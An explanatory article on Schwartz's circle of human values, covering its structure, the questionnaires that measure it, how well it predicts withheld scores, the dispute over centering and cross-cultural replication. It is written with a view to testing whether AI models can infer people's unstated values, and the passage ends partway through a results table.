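# Can the circle of human values be used to test whether AI can predict an individual's unstated values?

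## The circle of values and what extrapolating from it would mean

The theory of basic human values describes the broad goals people live by and how those goals support or obstruct one another. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1992, and it has since become the dominant model in research on values. Its central diagram, the value circle, arranges ten values in a ring, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting goals opposite each other.

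If a man says in a survey that tradition and obedience matter enormously to him, the circle suggests that novelty and adventure matter less to him. Extrapolating means predicting a value, or a value judgment, that a person has not stated from those they have. Researchers now ask AI models to make similar predictions. *AI and My Values* (2026) tested whether a language model could predict people's answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values from casual conversations, counting how often the model matched a person's answer exactly and how often it came within one or two points. A model could score well by using what the conversations reveal about the person, or merely by using knowledge of which values usually go together. Telling these apart requires knowing how well the circle alone predicts people's answers.

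### What counts as a value

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) defined values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or a group. A transsituational goal holds across situations, at work as much as at home. By this definition, security and independence are values, while thirst and a liking for blue ties are not. Attitudes and norms are not values either, because they concern particular actions, objects or situations. For example, wanting a stricter immigration law is an attitude, though it may well come from valuing a stable society.

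Two parts of the definition are important for prediction. The first is that values are described as "varying in importance". Nearly everybody thinks safety, kindness and freedom are good, so people differ mainly in how they rank them. Schwartz (2022) argues that this ranking guides action, because almost any choice serves some values and works against others. The second is that the definition does not require people to know their values. Schwartz holds that people are seldom aware of their values when making everyday decisions, and become aware of them mostly when two values they cherish conflict. A person may therefore have left a value unstated only because nothing ever brought it to mind.

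Schwartz derived his ten values by reasoning from three requirements that he thinks every human society faces: the needs of people as biological organisms, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because conversation and communal life run smoothly only if people hold back impulses that might hurt others. He also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, which would cover meaning in life and inner harmony, but left it out because he doubted that it followed from the three requirements. So if someone cares most about finding meaning in life, their most important value may have no place of its own on the circle.

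### The ring, its groups and its finer divisions

The table lists the values in their order around the circle. The last column gives the motive that, in Schwartz's account, each value shares with the one below it. Stimulation, in the bottom row, shares its motive with self-direction, in the top row.

| Value | What the person is after | Motive it shares with the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Trust in one's own judgment, ease with diversity |
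| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern for others above selfish interest |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Behaving in ways that keep close relationships sound |
| Conformity | Restraint, so as not to upset people or break social rules | Giving way to what society expects |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Keeping up arrangements that make life certain |
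| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Control as a defence against uncertainty |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | A wish for superiority and esteem |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Satisfaction centred on oneself |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | A taste for pleasant excitement |
| Stimulation | Novelty, thrills and challenge | Interest in new things for their own sake |

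Unlike the other values, tradition and conformity share a single wedge of the circle, because Schwartz takes them to have the same underlying goal. Conformity involves deferring to parents, teachers and bosses, whereas tradition involves deferring to long-standing customs and beliefs. Tradition sits on the outside of the wedge, which means it conflicts more strongly than conformity with the values on the opposite side of the circle.

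The ten values fall into four groups. On the circle, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (conformity, tradition and security), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

None of these borders is sharp. Schwartz compares the ring to a colour wheel, on which red shades into orange, and he has held from the start that dividing it into separate values is partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same ring into 19 values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012). They split self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action, power into dominance over people and control of resources, and security into personal and societal. They also split conformity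 into obeying rules and not upsetting people, benevolence into caring and dependability, and universalism into concern for justice, care for nature and tolerance. They left stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition whole, and added two values. Face, the protection of one's public image, sits between power and security, and humility sits between conformity and benevolence.

Dividing the circle into more than ten values allows more specific predictions. Schwartz and colleagues expected independence of thought to conflict most with tradition, because insisting on inherited ideas limits what a person may think. They expected independence of action to conflict most with obedience to rules. With only ten values, both predictions reduce to a general opposition between self-direction and the conservative values.

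### Three claims about the ring

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) state what the arrangement amounts to:

- Neighbouring values are compatible, and a person can pursue both in the same action. A parachute jump serves hedonism and stimulation together.
- Values on opposite sides conflict, and a person typically cannot pursue both in the same action. Stimulation and security are their example.
- Compatibility falls as the distance round the circle grows.

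These conflicts between values arise when somebody acts. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others who need it, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Defying an authority serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. But people take many actions, and Schwartz grants that they pursue competing values "at different times, and in different settings". For example, a surgeon can be ruthless about her career during the week and devoted to her family on Sunday.

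Prediction therefore also depends on the assumption that people who repeatedly feel torn between two goals come to rate one higher and the other lower. This is plausible, and researchers who look for the circle in survey data rely on it. But it is a claim about how people differ from one another, and it does not follow from the claim about single actions.

In survey data, the circle is a pattern of correlations called a circumplex. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) gives a definition that goes back to the psychologist Louis Guttman, in which each variable correlates most strongly with its neighbours on the circle, and the correlations fall with distance and are lowest between opposites. Opposite variables can correlate negatively, positively or not at all, provided that they correlate less than closer ones do. A high rating for one value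 therefore does not guarantee a low rating for the value opposite it.

The drawings also don't show how far apart the values are. Artists space the wedges evenly, but Schwartz and Cieciuch write that "the theory refers only to their order". A circumplex whose points may be unevenly spaced is called a quasi-circumplex, which is the version that fits Schwartz's theory. Schwartz and colleagues conclude in a footnote that two values facing each other on the page are likely to clash, but are not necessarily the pair that clashes most.

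The circle gives the order of the values but not the distances between them, so it supports only some comparisons. Moving around it from security in one direction leads to power, then achievement. Moving in the other direction leads to tradition and conformity, then benevolence. The theory therefore implies that security has more in common with power than with achievement, and more with conformity than with benevolence. The order doesn't show whether security has more in common with achievement or with benevolence. Settling that, or quantifying any of these relations, requires data.

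### How researchers measure values

The older of the two main questionnaires is the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS). It lists 56 or 57 abstract values, depending on the version, each with a short gloss, such as wealth (material possessions). Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, on a scale from 7 (supreme importance) through 3 (important) and 0 (not important) to −1 (a value they oppose). Before rating a list, they read it through and pick their most and least important values, which serve as reference points for rating the rest. Respondents must have abstract values in mind and be able to report on them, and according to Schwartz and Cieciuch, the survey worked less well with adolescents and people with less schooling.

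The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) avoids the difficulty by never mentioning values. Respondents read a description of a person, one or two sentences long, and rate how similar that person is to them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives this item for hedonism: "It is important to her to have a good time". The six answers go from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). Only two of them express dissimilarity, because people tend to find most values attractive and Schwartz wanted more room for distinctions among the answers that express similarity.

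The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The current long version, the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of the 19 values. The European Social Survey, a large cross-national study, used the 21-item version for its first eleven rounds and produced much of the data on the circle. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20-item scale that replaced it in the 2025–26 round. The items are now gender-neutral and nearly all one sentence long, for example "It is important to this person to be wealthy." Because the wording is new, researchers cannot compare the two scales' scores directly.

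Each version produces a value profile, which is a person's scores on all the values measured. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. This is called centering, and it makes the profile show the person's priorities instead of their general tendency to give high ratings.

### Four things to predict

Extrapolating a person's values can mean predicting their questionnaire score, their judgment on a new question, their behaviour, or what they would value after reflection. An invented respondent, Anna, illustrates the differences. She has filled in the PVQ-RR, and her answers put tradition, obedience to rules and societal security near the top.

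A researcher hides Anna's three answers on stimulation and asks for a prediction from her other 54. Stimulation is then a withheld value, because Anna has given her answers but the predictor cannot see them. The circle is directly relevant to this task because the evidence and the target are both positions on it. The prediction is also easy to check against the hidden answers. The experiment in *AI and My Values* had the same kind of target but used conversation as evidence, so success would mean something different. If Anna had mentioned her motorcycle, a model could rate her high on stimulation without using the circle, and perhaps even if the circle would predict a lower score.

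To predict a person's judgment on a new question from the circle, a researcher first has to work out which values the question touches. For example, the European Social Survey has asked respondents whether they agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, reasons that tradition and conformity should count against agreement, because the statement departs from long-standing family norms, and that universalism should count in favour, because universalism includes tolerance. Once a researcher has identified the value that goes most with an attitude and the one that goes least with it, the links to the remaining values should decline step by step around the circle from the first to the second. The circle therefore helps only indirectly, and it depends on an interpretation of the question that comes from outside it. It also describes a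 tendency among many respondents, which Anna may not follow if, for example, she has a gay son.

**Behaviour** depends on circumstances as well as values. Schwartz holds that a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant in the situation, and the questionnaires leave situations out by design. Circumstances also affect how freely people can act on their values. In Schwartz's examples, the wealthy can pursue power more easily than others, and parents of young children avoid risky pastimes however much they might enjoy them. Two people with identical profiles may therefore act quite differently, and a predictor given only the profiles could not tell who would do what. An observer can at least check the prediction by watching what Anna does.

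**What she would value after reflection.** This is the most ambitious sense, and its best-known form comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asked what an extremely capable AI should do on humanity's behalf. In its starting example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. What Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extended the idea to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In a harder case, Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, reasoning that a Fred with less hatred would look back on the wish with horror.

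Yudkowsky thought that working out such a volition might take a complete readout of the person's brain state, or at least an approximate model of the mind. Even then, he expected some volitions to be unpredictable or inconsistent, and others to be so different from the person's present values that the person could not understand them. A value profile provides far less information than a brain readout or a model of the mind. More importantly, survey answers contain no data on what a person's extrapolated volition would be. They record how people see themselves when asked, and the newest European questionnaire makes this explicit. When Sommer and colleagues tested it in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they had been before the war or as they were today, and the team added the word "now" to the instructions.

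Asking Anna again in ten years would not fill the gap. Her answers might change, but age, jobs and hardship also change people's values, so a later rating is not necessarily wiser. A defender of the circle could reply that its conflicts arise from permanent conditions of human life, so even a perfectly informed Anna would have to trade tradition against novelty. That may be true, but knowing that she faced this choice would not show which she would favor.

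## What the circle can predict in principle

The ring gives an order but no numbers. To put a number on a hidden answer, a researcher has to assume something about how a person's ratings rise and fall around the ring. The usual assumption is a cosine curve, which has one peak, one trough directly opposite, and a smooth slope between them. Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018), in *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*, used such a curve to describe one person at a time. Their subject was vocational interests, which psychologists also arrange in a circle, but the formula carries over to values unchanged:

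score on value j = m + a·cos(θj − φ) + error

- **m** is the person's general level, the height around which all of that person's ratings swing.
- **θj** (theta) is the angle at which value j sits on the ring. It is the same for everybody.
- **φ** (phi) is the angle at which this person's curve peaks, so it marks what the person cares about most.
- **a** is the height of the peak above m. Somebody with an a of zero rates everything alike.
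- **Error** is whatever the curve misses. It includes slips and misreadings, but also real preferences that don't fit the pattern, such as a love of motorcycles in an otherwise cautious person.

Once the angles are known, three numbers (m, a and φ) determine the whole curve, so a researcher needs at least three scores to draw it. A person's positions on the ring's two broad oppositions give the same information as a and φ, just as map coordinates can replace a distance and a bearing. *European norms and equations for a two dimensional presentation of values* (Verkasalo, Lönnqvist and colleagues, 2009) provides equations for computing both positions from the 21-item questionnaire.

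### Anna's missing quarter

Suppose the researcher now hides a different part of Anna's answers, the ones on self-enhancement. We can treat the four groups of values as if they sat exactly a quarter-turn apart, with conservation at 0°, self-transcendence at 90°, openness to change at 180° and self-enhancement at 270°. Anna averages 5.2 on conservation, 4.6 on self-transcendence and 3.8 on openness.

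Conservation and openness lie opposite each other, so whatever the curve adds to one it takes from the other. Their average therefore gives her general level: m = (5.2 + 3.8)/2 = 4.5. Self-transcendence stands 0.1 above that level. Self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence, so the curve puts it 0.1 below, at 4.4. (The full fit has a = 0.71 and φ = 8°, which means that Anna's peak lies almost exactly on conservation.)

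Anna's strong preference for conservation over openness barely affects this prediction, because that axis is at right angles to the one the researcher is asking about. The prediction depends mainly on her general level and her slight preference for self-transcendence.

The prediction also assumes that the values are spaced exactly 90° apart, which the theory does not guarantee. If self-enhancement were at 250°, the same curve would give 4.2, and at 290° it would give 4.6. According to the documentation for circumplex, a software package for fitting such curves, users often don't test the more basic assumption that their scales form a circle at the stated angles.

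### How much error the rule can stand

The prediction of 4.4 is the sum of two scores minus a third (5.2 + 3.8 − 4.6), and each score has its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances (average squared deviations) add up, even when a score is subtracted. So if the errors are also equally large, the prediction has three times the error variance of a single score. Anna's actual answer, which the researcher compares with the prediction, has an error of the same size, so the gap between the two has four times the error variance of a single score.

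A simple alternative is to ignore Anna and guess the population's average. The mean squared error of that guess equals the total variance of the score, so the circle rule is more accurate only if error makes up less than a quarter of the total variance. If measurement error were the only kind of error, the score would need a reliability above .75.

Few value scores are that reliable. The 2012 round of the European Social Survey gave the 21-item questionnaire to 54,673 people in 29 countries, and the German research institute GESIS calculated reliabilities from .40 for tradition to .72 for achievement. None of the ten values reaches the required reliability. Schwartz reports that the ten values average .77 on the 57-item PVQ-RR, which is just above the required level.

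Shrinking the rule's predictions, which means moving them part of the way back toward the population mean, makes them more accurate. Suppose error makes up 40 percent of the variance in scores, about what the European reliabilities imply. Without shrinkage, the three-score rule has an average squared miss of 1.6 times that variance, much worse than guessing the mean. Its predictions vary 1.8 times as much as a single score, with 0.6 coming from real differences between people and 1.2 (three times 0.4) from error. The average squared miss is therefore smallest if we keep 0.6/1.8, or one third, of the predicted deviation from the mean. It then falls to 0.8 times the variance, a fifth lower than guessing the mean.

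Europeans in 2012 averaged about 3.8 on the power and achievement items. With that much error in her scores, the shrunken prediction for Anna is a third of the way from 3.8 to 4.4, or 4.0. Shrinking can't make a weak predictor strong, but it keeps a weak one from predicting worse than the population mean would, since a useless rule gets a weight of zero and the prediction is then the mean itself.

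Predictions also improve when more of the profile is visible. With nine of ten evenly spaced values visible, a researcher can fit a curve to all nine, which averages out much of the error. The multiple falls from four to 10/7, about 1.4, and the rule beats the population mean as long as error is less than 70 percent of the variance. By GESIS's overall figures, measurement error alone would not exceed that limit for any of the ten values.

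### From correlations to single people

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, calculated how the ten values correlated in the same 2012 survey, using people's raw ratings. All but one of the 45 pairs correlated positively. The correlations ranged from −.04 to .57, with an average of .27. The table shows how well each of these three correlations would let someone predict a person's score on one value from their score on another.

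| Correlation (r) | Variance explained (r²) | Remaining error, as a share of the error from guessing the mean | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| −.04 (lowest) | 0.2% | 99.9% | 51% |
| .27 (average) | 7% | 96% | 59% |
| .57 (highest) | 32% | 82% | 69% |

The last column comes from the formula 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes bell-shaped scores. It gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher on the first value also scores higher on the second. For the lowest correlation this chance is 49 percent, just below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so the predictor does better by guessing that the person who scores higher on the first value scores lower on the second.

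A person's score on one value is a poor predictor of their score on another. Scores on the six-point scale typically lie about one point from the average. For the most closely related pair of values in Europe, predicting one score from the other reduces the typical error to about 0.8 of a point and still gets three comparisons in ten wrong.

The cosine model can account for the lack of clearly negative correlations, even though the theory says that some values conflict. Suppose that the values and people's peaks are both spread evenly around the circle. The correlation between two values then equals the share of variance from people's general level, plus the share from the circle multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the values. The model closely reproduces the European figures if general level accounts for 30 percent of the variance, the circle for 30 percent and error for 40 percent.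 It then gives correlations of .54 between neighbouring values, 0 between opposite values and .27 on average across all pairs. Opposite values correlate 0 because differences in general level raise every correlation by .30 and the circle lowers theirs by the same amount.

If the average correlation between values is .27, a person's mean rating on nine values correlates about .46 with their rating on the tenth. Knowing only how highly people rate values overall would therefore be enough to explain a fifth of the variance and rank two people correctly 65 percent of the time. Fitting the curve to all nine values and shrinking the result would raise the correlation to .68, the variance explained to 47 percent and the correct rankings to 74 percent. These higher figures are a best case because they assume that no one has a lasting preference that departs from the curve. Nearly half of the variance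 they explain can be explained without the circle, which matters to anyone who wants to credit a predictor with understanding people's values.

### The ceiling that reliability sets

No predictor can foresee random error in an answer. Even one that knew everyone's true standing on a value could explain only a share of the measured score's variance equal to the score's reliability. The highest possible correlation between predicted and measured scores is therefore the square root of the reliability. The next table gives this limit for the average reliabilities that Schwartz reports for his questionnaires.

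| Questionnaire | Average reliability | Highest possible correlation | Best possible rate of correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ, 21 items | .57 | .75 | 77% |
| SVS | .61 | .78 | 79% |
| PVQ, 40 items | .64 | .80 | 80% |
| PVQ-RR, scored for 19 values | .72 | .85 | 82% |
| PVQ-RR, scored for 10 values | .77 | .88 | 84% |

Reliability varies widely around the averages. In the 2012 survey, GESIS found reliabilities from .15 for tradition in Denmark to .85 for hedonism in Bulgaria. A perfect judge of people's values would therefore correlate only .39 with Danes' measured scores for tradition, but .92 with Bulgarians' scores for hedonism.

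These reliabilities measure how well the few items for each value agree with one another, and they may be too low. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, explains that he chose items to cover different sides of a value. The power items, for example, cover both wealth and authority, and a person may well want one without the other. He also reports two studies in which students answered the PVQ twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany. Scores from the two occasions correlated between .62 and .88, which would put the ceilings between .79 and .94. Correlating repeated answers treats a lasting quirk in how someone answers one item as real rather than as error, which seems fair if the task is to predict answers to those same items.

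Measurement error also makes the evidence a predictor starts from less reliable. GESIS estimated the correlations between values among German respondents with measurement error removed, and they ranged from −.36, between tradition and stimulation, to .98, between achievement and power. The circle may therefore be much clearer in people's underlying values than in their answers. But a test can only check predictions against answers, and a correlation of .98 means the questionnaire barely distinguished achievement from power.

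### The dispute over centering

Two respondents can have profiles of the same shape even though one gives mostly fives and sixes and the other mostly threes and fours. The first may care more about everything, or may just give high ratings more freely, which would be a difference in response style. Centering subtracts each person's average from their ratings, which removes the difference as if it were only response style. In the cosine model, this removes m and leaves a and φ.

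Schwartz calls it "critical to correct for individual differences in use of the response scale". He holds that people act on how they rank competing values, so he wants researchers to measure the ranking, which stays the same if a person rates every value one point higher. He accepts either centering the scores or keeping the raw scores and adjusting for each person's mean rating in the statistical analysis.

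GESIS recommends centering when comparing people or groups and when correlating single values with other variables. It recommends raw scores when studying how the values relate to each other and when using several values at once as predictors. Centering is a correction made after the ratings are collected. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of personal values* that the questionnaires used to test the theory did not ask directly about relative importance. People rated each value separately, and researchers worked out the priorities afterwards.

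The correction affects the correlations between values through arithmetic alone. Each person's ten centered scores add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is also zero. That variance is the sum of the ten scores' variances and 90 covariances, one for each ordered pair of values. If the ten variances are equal, the covariances must average minus one ninth of a variance, so the correlations average −.11. This would be true whatever people valued, even if they had answered at random.

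Under the 30–30–40 split, centering changes the correlation between opposite values from 0 to −.52 and the correlation between neighbouring values from .54 to .31. The split also implies that centered scores should vary about 81 percent as widely as raw ones, and in the GESIS figures the average is 82 percent. A strong negative correlation between tradition and stimulation in centered data can therefore appear even when the original ratings are uncorrelated. It means that people who rank one of these values high tend to rank the other lower, though they may care about it as much as other people do.

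Using centered rather than raw ratings can change a finding substantially. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies of values and personality in which power correlated −.57 with agreeableness in studies that used centered ratings and −.25 in studies that used raw ones.

Borg and Bardi compared centered and uncentered scores in six samples to see what else centering does. The samples included 327 British psychology students, 75 Iranian students and the full European survey. In every sample, people's mean ratings correlated at least .978 with the strongest single pattern in the data, which accounted for between 27 and 46 percent of the variance. Centering therefore removes the strongest pattern in how people answer, whether or not that pattern has anything to do with values.

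They then mapped the values by multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together, and measured the misfit between map and data. When they forced the values onto a perfect circle, centering improved the fit in all six samples. In the European data, the misfit fell from .101 to .045. When they let each value go wherever it fitted best, centering made the fit slightly worse in all six, though in the European data the misfit rose only from .038 to .039. The ring appeared with or without centering, so centering makes it rounder but does not create it. The results were similar for maps that also included the respondents, where raw ratings needed a third dimension that mostly reflected people's mean ratings.

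Raw scores produced the largest correlation with each of eight questions about well-being, religion and social life in the European survey. Self-direction correlated .23 with having a sense of direction in life, but only .11 after centering. People's mean rating, which centering removes, correlated .22 with that question and .24 with feeling positive about oneself. Borg and Bardi suggest that the mean partly measures how much somebody lives by values of any kind, which they call value-guidedness.

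That is possible, but their data fit a more mundane explanation about as well. Someone who picks generous answers when rating values may also do so when rating their own happiness. The mean was much more weakly related to answers about particular habits. It correlated only .07 with attendance at religious services and .09 with meeting friends, while tradition correlated with attendance almost equally before and after centering (.27 and .26). However, Schwartz reports evidence from Finland and Israel that people who try to look good by their society's standards are no more likely than others to call values important. That rules out one kind of response style, but not a habit of using the top of the scale.

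Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should center ratings. So does Rudnev (2021) in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, which reports simulations where the true scores were known. When the data contained a common factor that raised or lowered all of a person's ratings together, centering recovered the true scores better, except when the values were consistently and positively correlated with each other. In real surveys nobody knows which of these situations holds, because a shared habit of giving high ratings and a shared devotion to values both produce widespread positive correlations.

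### How centering can give the answer away

Centering poses a more immediate problem for a prediction test. The ten centered scores add up to zero, so any nine of them determine the tenth. If the test withholds one score and supplies the other nine, the AI can calculate the missing score without knowing anything about how values relate to each other. *Factor analysis of ipsative data* describes how the same dependence makes the covariance matrix singular, meaning that one column can be calculated from the others, which causes standard methods of factor analysis to break down.

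Suppose that Anna unexpectedly averages 5.6 on self-enhancement. Her mean over the four groups is then 4.8, and her centered scores are 0.4 for conservation, −0.2 for self-transcendence, −1.0 for openness and 0.8 for self-enhancement. If a researcher centers the scores before hiding self-enhancement, the predictor receives 0.4, −0.2 and −1.0. These sum to −0.8, and all four centered scores must sum to zero, so the missing score must be 0.8. This arithmetic gives the exact answer without any knowledge of Anna or of values. The circle rule, applied to her raw scores, predicts 4.4, which is 1.2 too low.

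The leak takes several forms. In the European survey, researchers usually subtract the mean of all 21 items, and universalism has three items where every other value has two. The resulting scores add up to zero only if universalism is counted one and a half times, but a predictor that knows this can recover a missing score exactly. Hiding two values instead of one still reveals their sum. Schwartz's other correction also leaks if the predictor sees a person's overall mean along with nine raw scores, because the tenth score is ten times the mean minus the sum of the other nine.

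Hiding the value before computing the mean closes the leak. The researcher averages only the visible scores, then asks how far the hidden rating lies above or below that average. Anna's three visible scores average 4.5. Her hidden self-enhancement score of 5.6 is 1.1 higher, and that difference cannot be calculated from the visible scores.

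## How well the circle replicates across countries

The cosine rule can work only where people's values fall in roughly the order that Schwartz proposed. He first tested this on a large scale in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), using samples from 20 countries. Most value words seemed to mean much the same thing in most groups, and the values were organised along the circle's two broad oppositions. By 1994 Schwartz had evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 from six countries answered a picture survey, and their values already had the broad structure typical of adults.

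### How to read a map of values

Most of this evidence consists of maps drawn by multidimensional scaling. A questionnaire with 56 value words yields 1,540 correlations, one for each pair of words. A computer program places the words as points on a flat map so that the distances match the correlations as closely as possible, with stronger correlations shown as shorter distances. The researcher then checks whether straight lines from the middle can divide the map into wedges in the predicted order, each containing the words for one value.

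Only the distances between points on such a map have meaning. The map can be rotated or flipped, so it doesn't matter whether security ends up at the top or on the left. A point near the middle is about equally far from every part of the ring, so its correlations hardly distinguish one side from the other. Some misfit is also expected, because two dimensions can rarely represent 1,540 correlations exactly.

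Dividing the map into wedges requires judgment, and some words fall in the wrong wedge. Schwartz and Sagiv examined 88 samples from 40 countries in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* (1995) and found that in an average sample, about 16 percent of the words, or nine out of 56, fell outside the wedge for the value they were meant to measure. A later analysis of 53 samples of teachers compared each sample's map with the overall map and found an average agreement of only .525, where 1 is a perfect match. The circle was therefore clear in the combined data long before researchers could rely on finding it in a particular sample.

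### Forty-nine groups and one target

The main evidence for the newer ring of 19 values comes from *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022), which analysed 53,472 people's answers to 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR. The data came from researchers around the world who had asked Schwartz for the questionnaire and agreed to share the values data they collected between 2017 and 2020.

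The samples therefore vary widely, from 226 Romanians to 6,867 Americans, and most are convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach. In 20 of the 49 groups the average age is 25 or lower, which suggests that many of those groups consist largely of students. Students tend to have more schooling than others in their country and more practice with questionnaires, so their answers may be more consistent.

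The reliabilities of the 19 values averaged .70, and 15 of the values exceeded .60 in at least 41 groups. Of the other four, independence of thought exceeded .60 in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility, which averaged .47, in only four. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that a few similar questions can't measure humility well because it combines self-restraint with putting others first. The four broad categories of values were more reliable, averaging .84, and each exceeded .70 in every group.

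To find the order of the values, Schwartz and Cieciuch centered the scores, pooled the correlations with equal weight for every group, and drew one map. All 19 values came out in the predicted order, but they were unevenly spaced. Values from the same broad category bunched together, leaving wide gaps between conservation and self-enhancement, where only face fell, and between self-transcendence and conservation, where only humility fell. Societal security lay closer to the middle of the map than the theory suggests, because it correlated more with universalism than expected.

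This perfect order describes an average of 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch also drew a map for each group and rotated it to match the pooled map as closely as possible. They compared the two sets of coordinates using Tucker's phi, a coefficient that equals 1 when one set is a stretched or shrunken copy of the other. On the horizontal dimension, which separates values focused on oneself from values focused on others, all 49 groups exceeded the usual threshold of .90, and the average was .964. On the vertical dimension, 40 groups exceeded .90, and the average was .930. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below .85, which counts as a clear mismatch.

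The maps have to be rotated because their orientation is arbitrary. The choice of target is defensible, since the theory specifies no distances and so gives no basis for an evenly spaced one. But this target means that each group is compared with the average of all the groups, including itself, rather than directly with the theory. If most groups departed from the theory in the same way, the target would have moved with them, and the departure would have counted as agreement.

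The coefficient can also be high when some neighbouring values have swapped places. Suppose the target values are evenly spaced on a ring, and a group's values differ from them only by random shifts along it. The mean phi for the two dimensions, .947, then corresponds to a typical shift of about 19 degrees. Neighbours on a ring of 19 values are also about 19 degrees apart, so about a quarter of neighbouring pairs would swap. Agreement was similar with ten values, but their neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so fewer than one pair in ten would swap. A high phi is therefore much better evidence for the order of the ten values in most groups than for the order of the 19.

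### China, and a test with forced choices

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 in 2023 and 2024. The scales' reliabilities resembled the international ones, with an average of .69 and a low of .47 for humility. The four broad groups of values were arranged as predicted, but some single values were not. Dependability landed between self-enhancement and conservation, across the map from caring, although the theory treats the two as halves of benevolence. Both kinds of security lay near universalism.

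Wang and colleagues attribute this to Chinese culture. They argue that Confucian teaching prizes trustworthiness and that people who want success or power need others to trust them. That is possible, but the three dependability items agreed with each other only loosely (.55), so they may not measure a single thing. Wang and colleagues also write that the displacement matches Schwartz and Cieciuch's results, presumably the map for China. If so, the Chinese group passed the phi test on both dimensions even though half of benevolence was on the wrong side of the circle. A predictor based on the theoretical order would wrongly use a Chinese respondent's answers on caring to estimate dependability.

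The Chinese ring also varied with age. The map for people aged 51 to 60 matched the map for the whole sample with coefficients of only .78 and .48. That group had only 91 people, so chance may explain much of the mismatch, but the map for the 577 people in their thirties also fell below .85 on one dimension. About 70 percent of the respondents whose age and sex were known were 20 or younger, so the comparison was largely with teenagers. Earlier Chinese results were also uneven. Wang and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which five of six Chinese samples fitted the theory rather poorly, and a later study of 10,652 university students that found the expected ring.

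All of these studies used ratings, so a habit of rating everything highly could affect any of them. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019) used forced choices instead. Respondents saw a few options at a time and picked the most and least important, so they could not call everything important. Three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, supported the ring of 19 values and a new value, concern for animal welfare. In the third, the forced choices also agreed with PVQ-RR scores and with behaviour that expresses the values.

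That is good evidence that the ring does not depend on rating scales, but weaker evidence that opposite values conflict. Picking one value as best rules out picking the others in that set, and if researchers score each value by its best picks minus its worst picks, the scores add up to zero. This builds in the same negative correlations that centering does.

### A stricter test

Steinmetz and colleagues object that researchers have mostly judged the maps by eye, and that multidimensional scaling is biased towards showing circles. For example, if ten values all correlated equally with one another, no flat map could place them at equal distances. The program would spread them around the middle, and the result might look like a rough ring even though the correlations had no circular pattern.

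This weakens the evidence from the ring's shape more than the evidence from its order. Ten values can go round a ring in 181,440 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, so the bias can't explain why something close to Schwartz's order keeps appearing. Researchers can still influence the result by choosing the program's starting arrangement. When their usual starting arrangement failed, Schwartz and Cieciuch began with the 19 values evenly spaced on a circle.

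Steinmetz and colleagues fitted a quasi-circumplex model, in which the correlation between two values depends on the angle between them. Their software estimates each value's angle from the data, measures how far the model's correlations are from the observed ones, and estimates the correlation between opposite points on the circle, corrected for measurement error. They found 392 suitable studies in the literature, but only 42 included a correlation table. They asked the other researchers for theirs and added data from the European Social Survey, which gave them 318 tables covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. Students or adolescents made up 39 percent of the samples.

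The correlations differed too much between samples to be averaged, so Steinmetz and colleagues sorted the correlation tables into eight clusters with similar patterns, regardless of country, and tested the model in each. They considered the fit acceptable if the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit, was below .06.

| Typical samples in the cluster | Tables | Misfit (RMSEA) | Match with Schwartz's order | Correlation between opposites |
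|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin European and Latin American students | 47 | .046 | Very good | −.11 |
| German-speaking and Nordic countries, European Social Survey | 50 | .057 | Good | −.20 |
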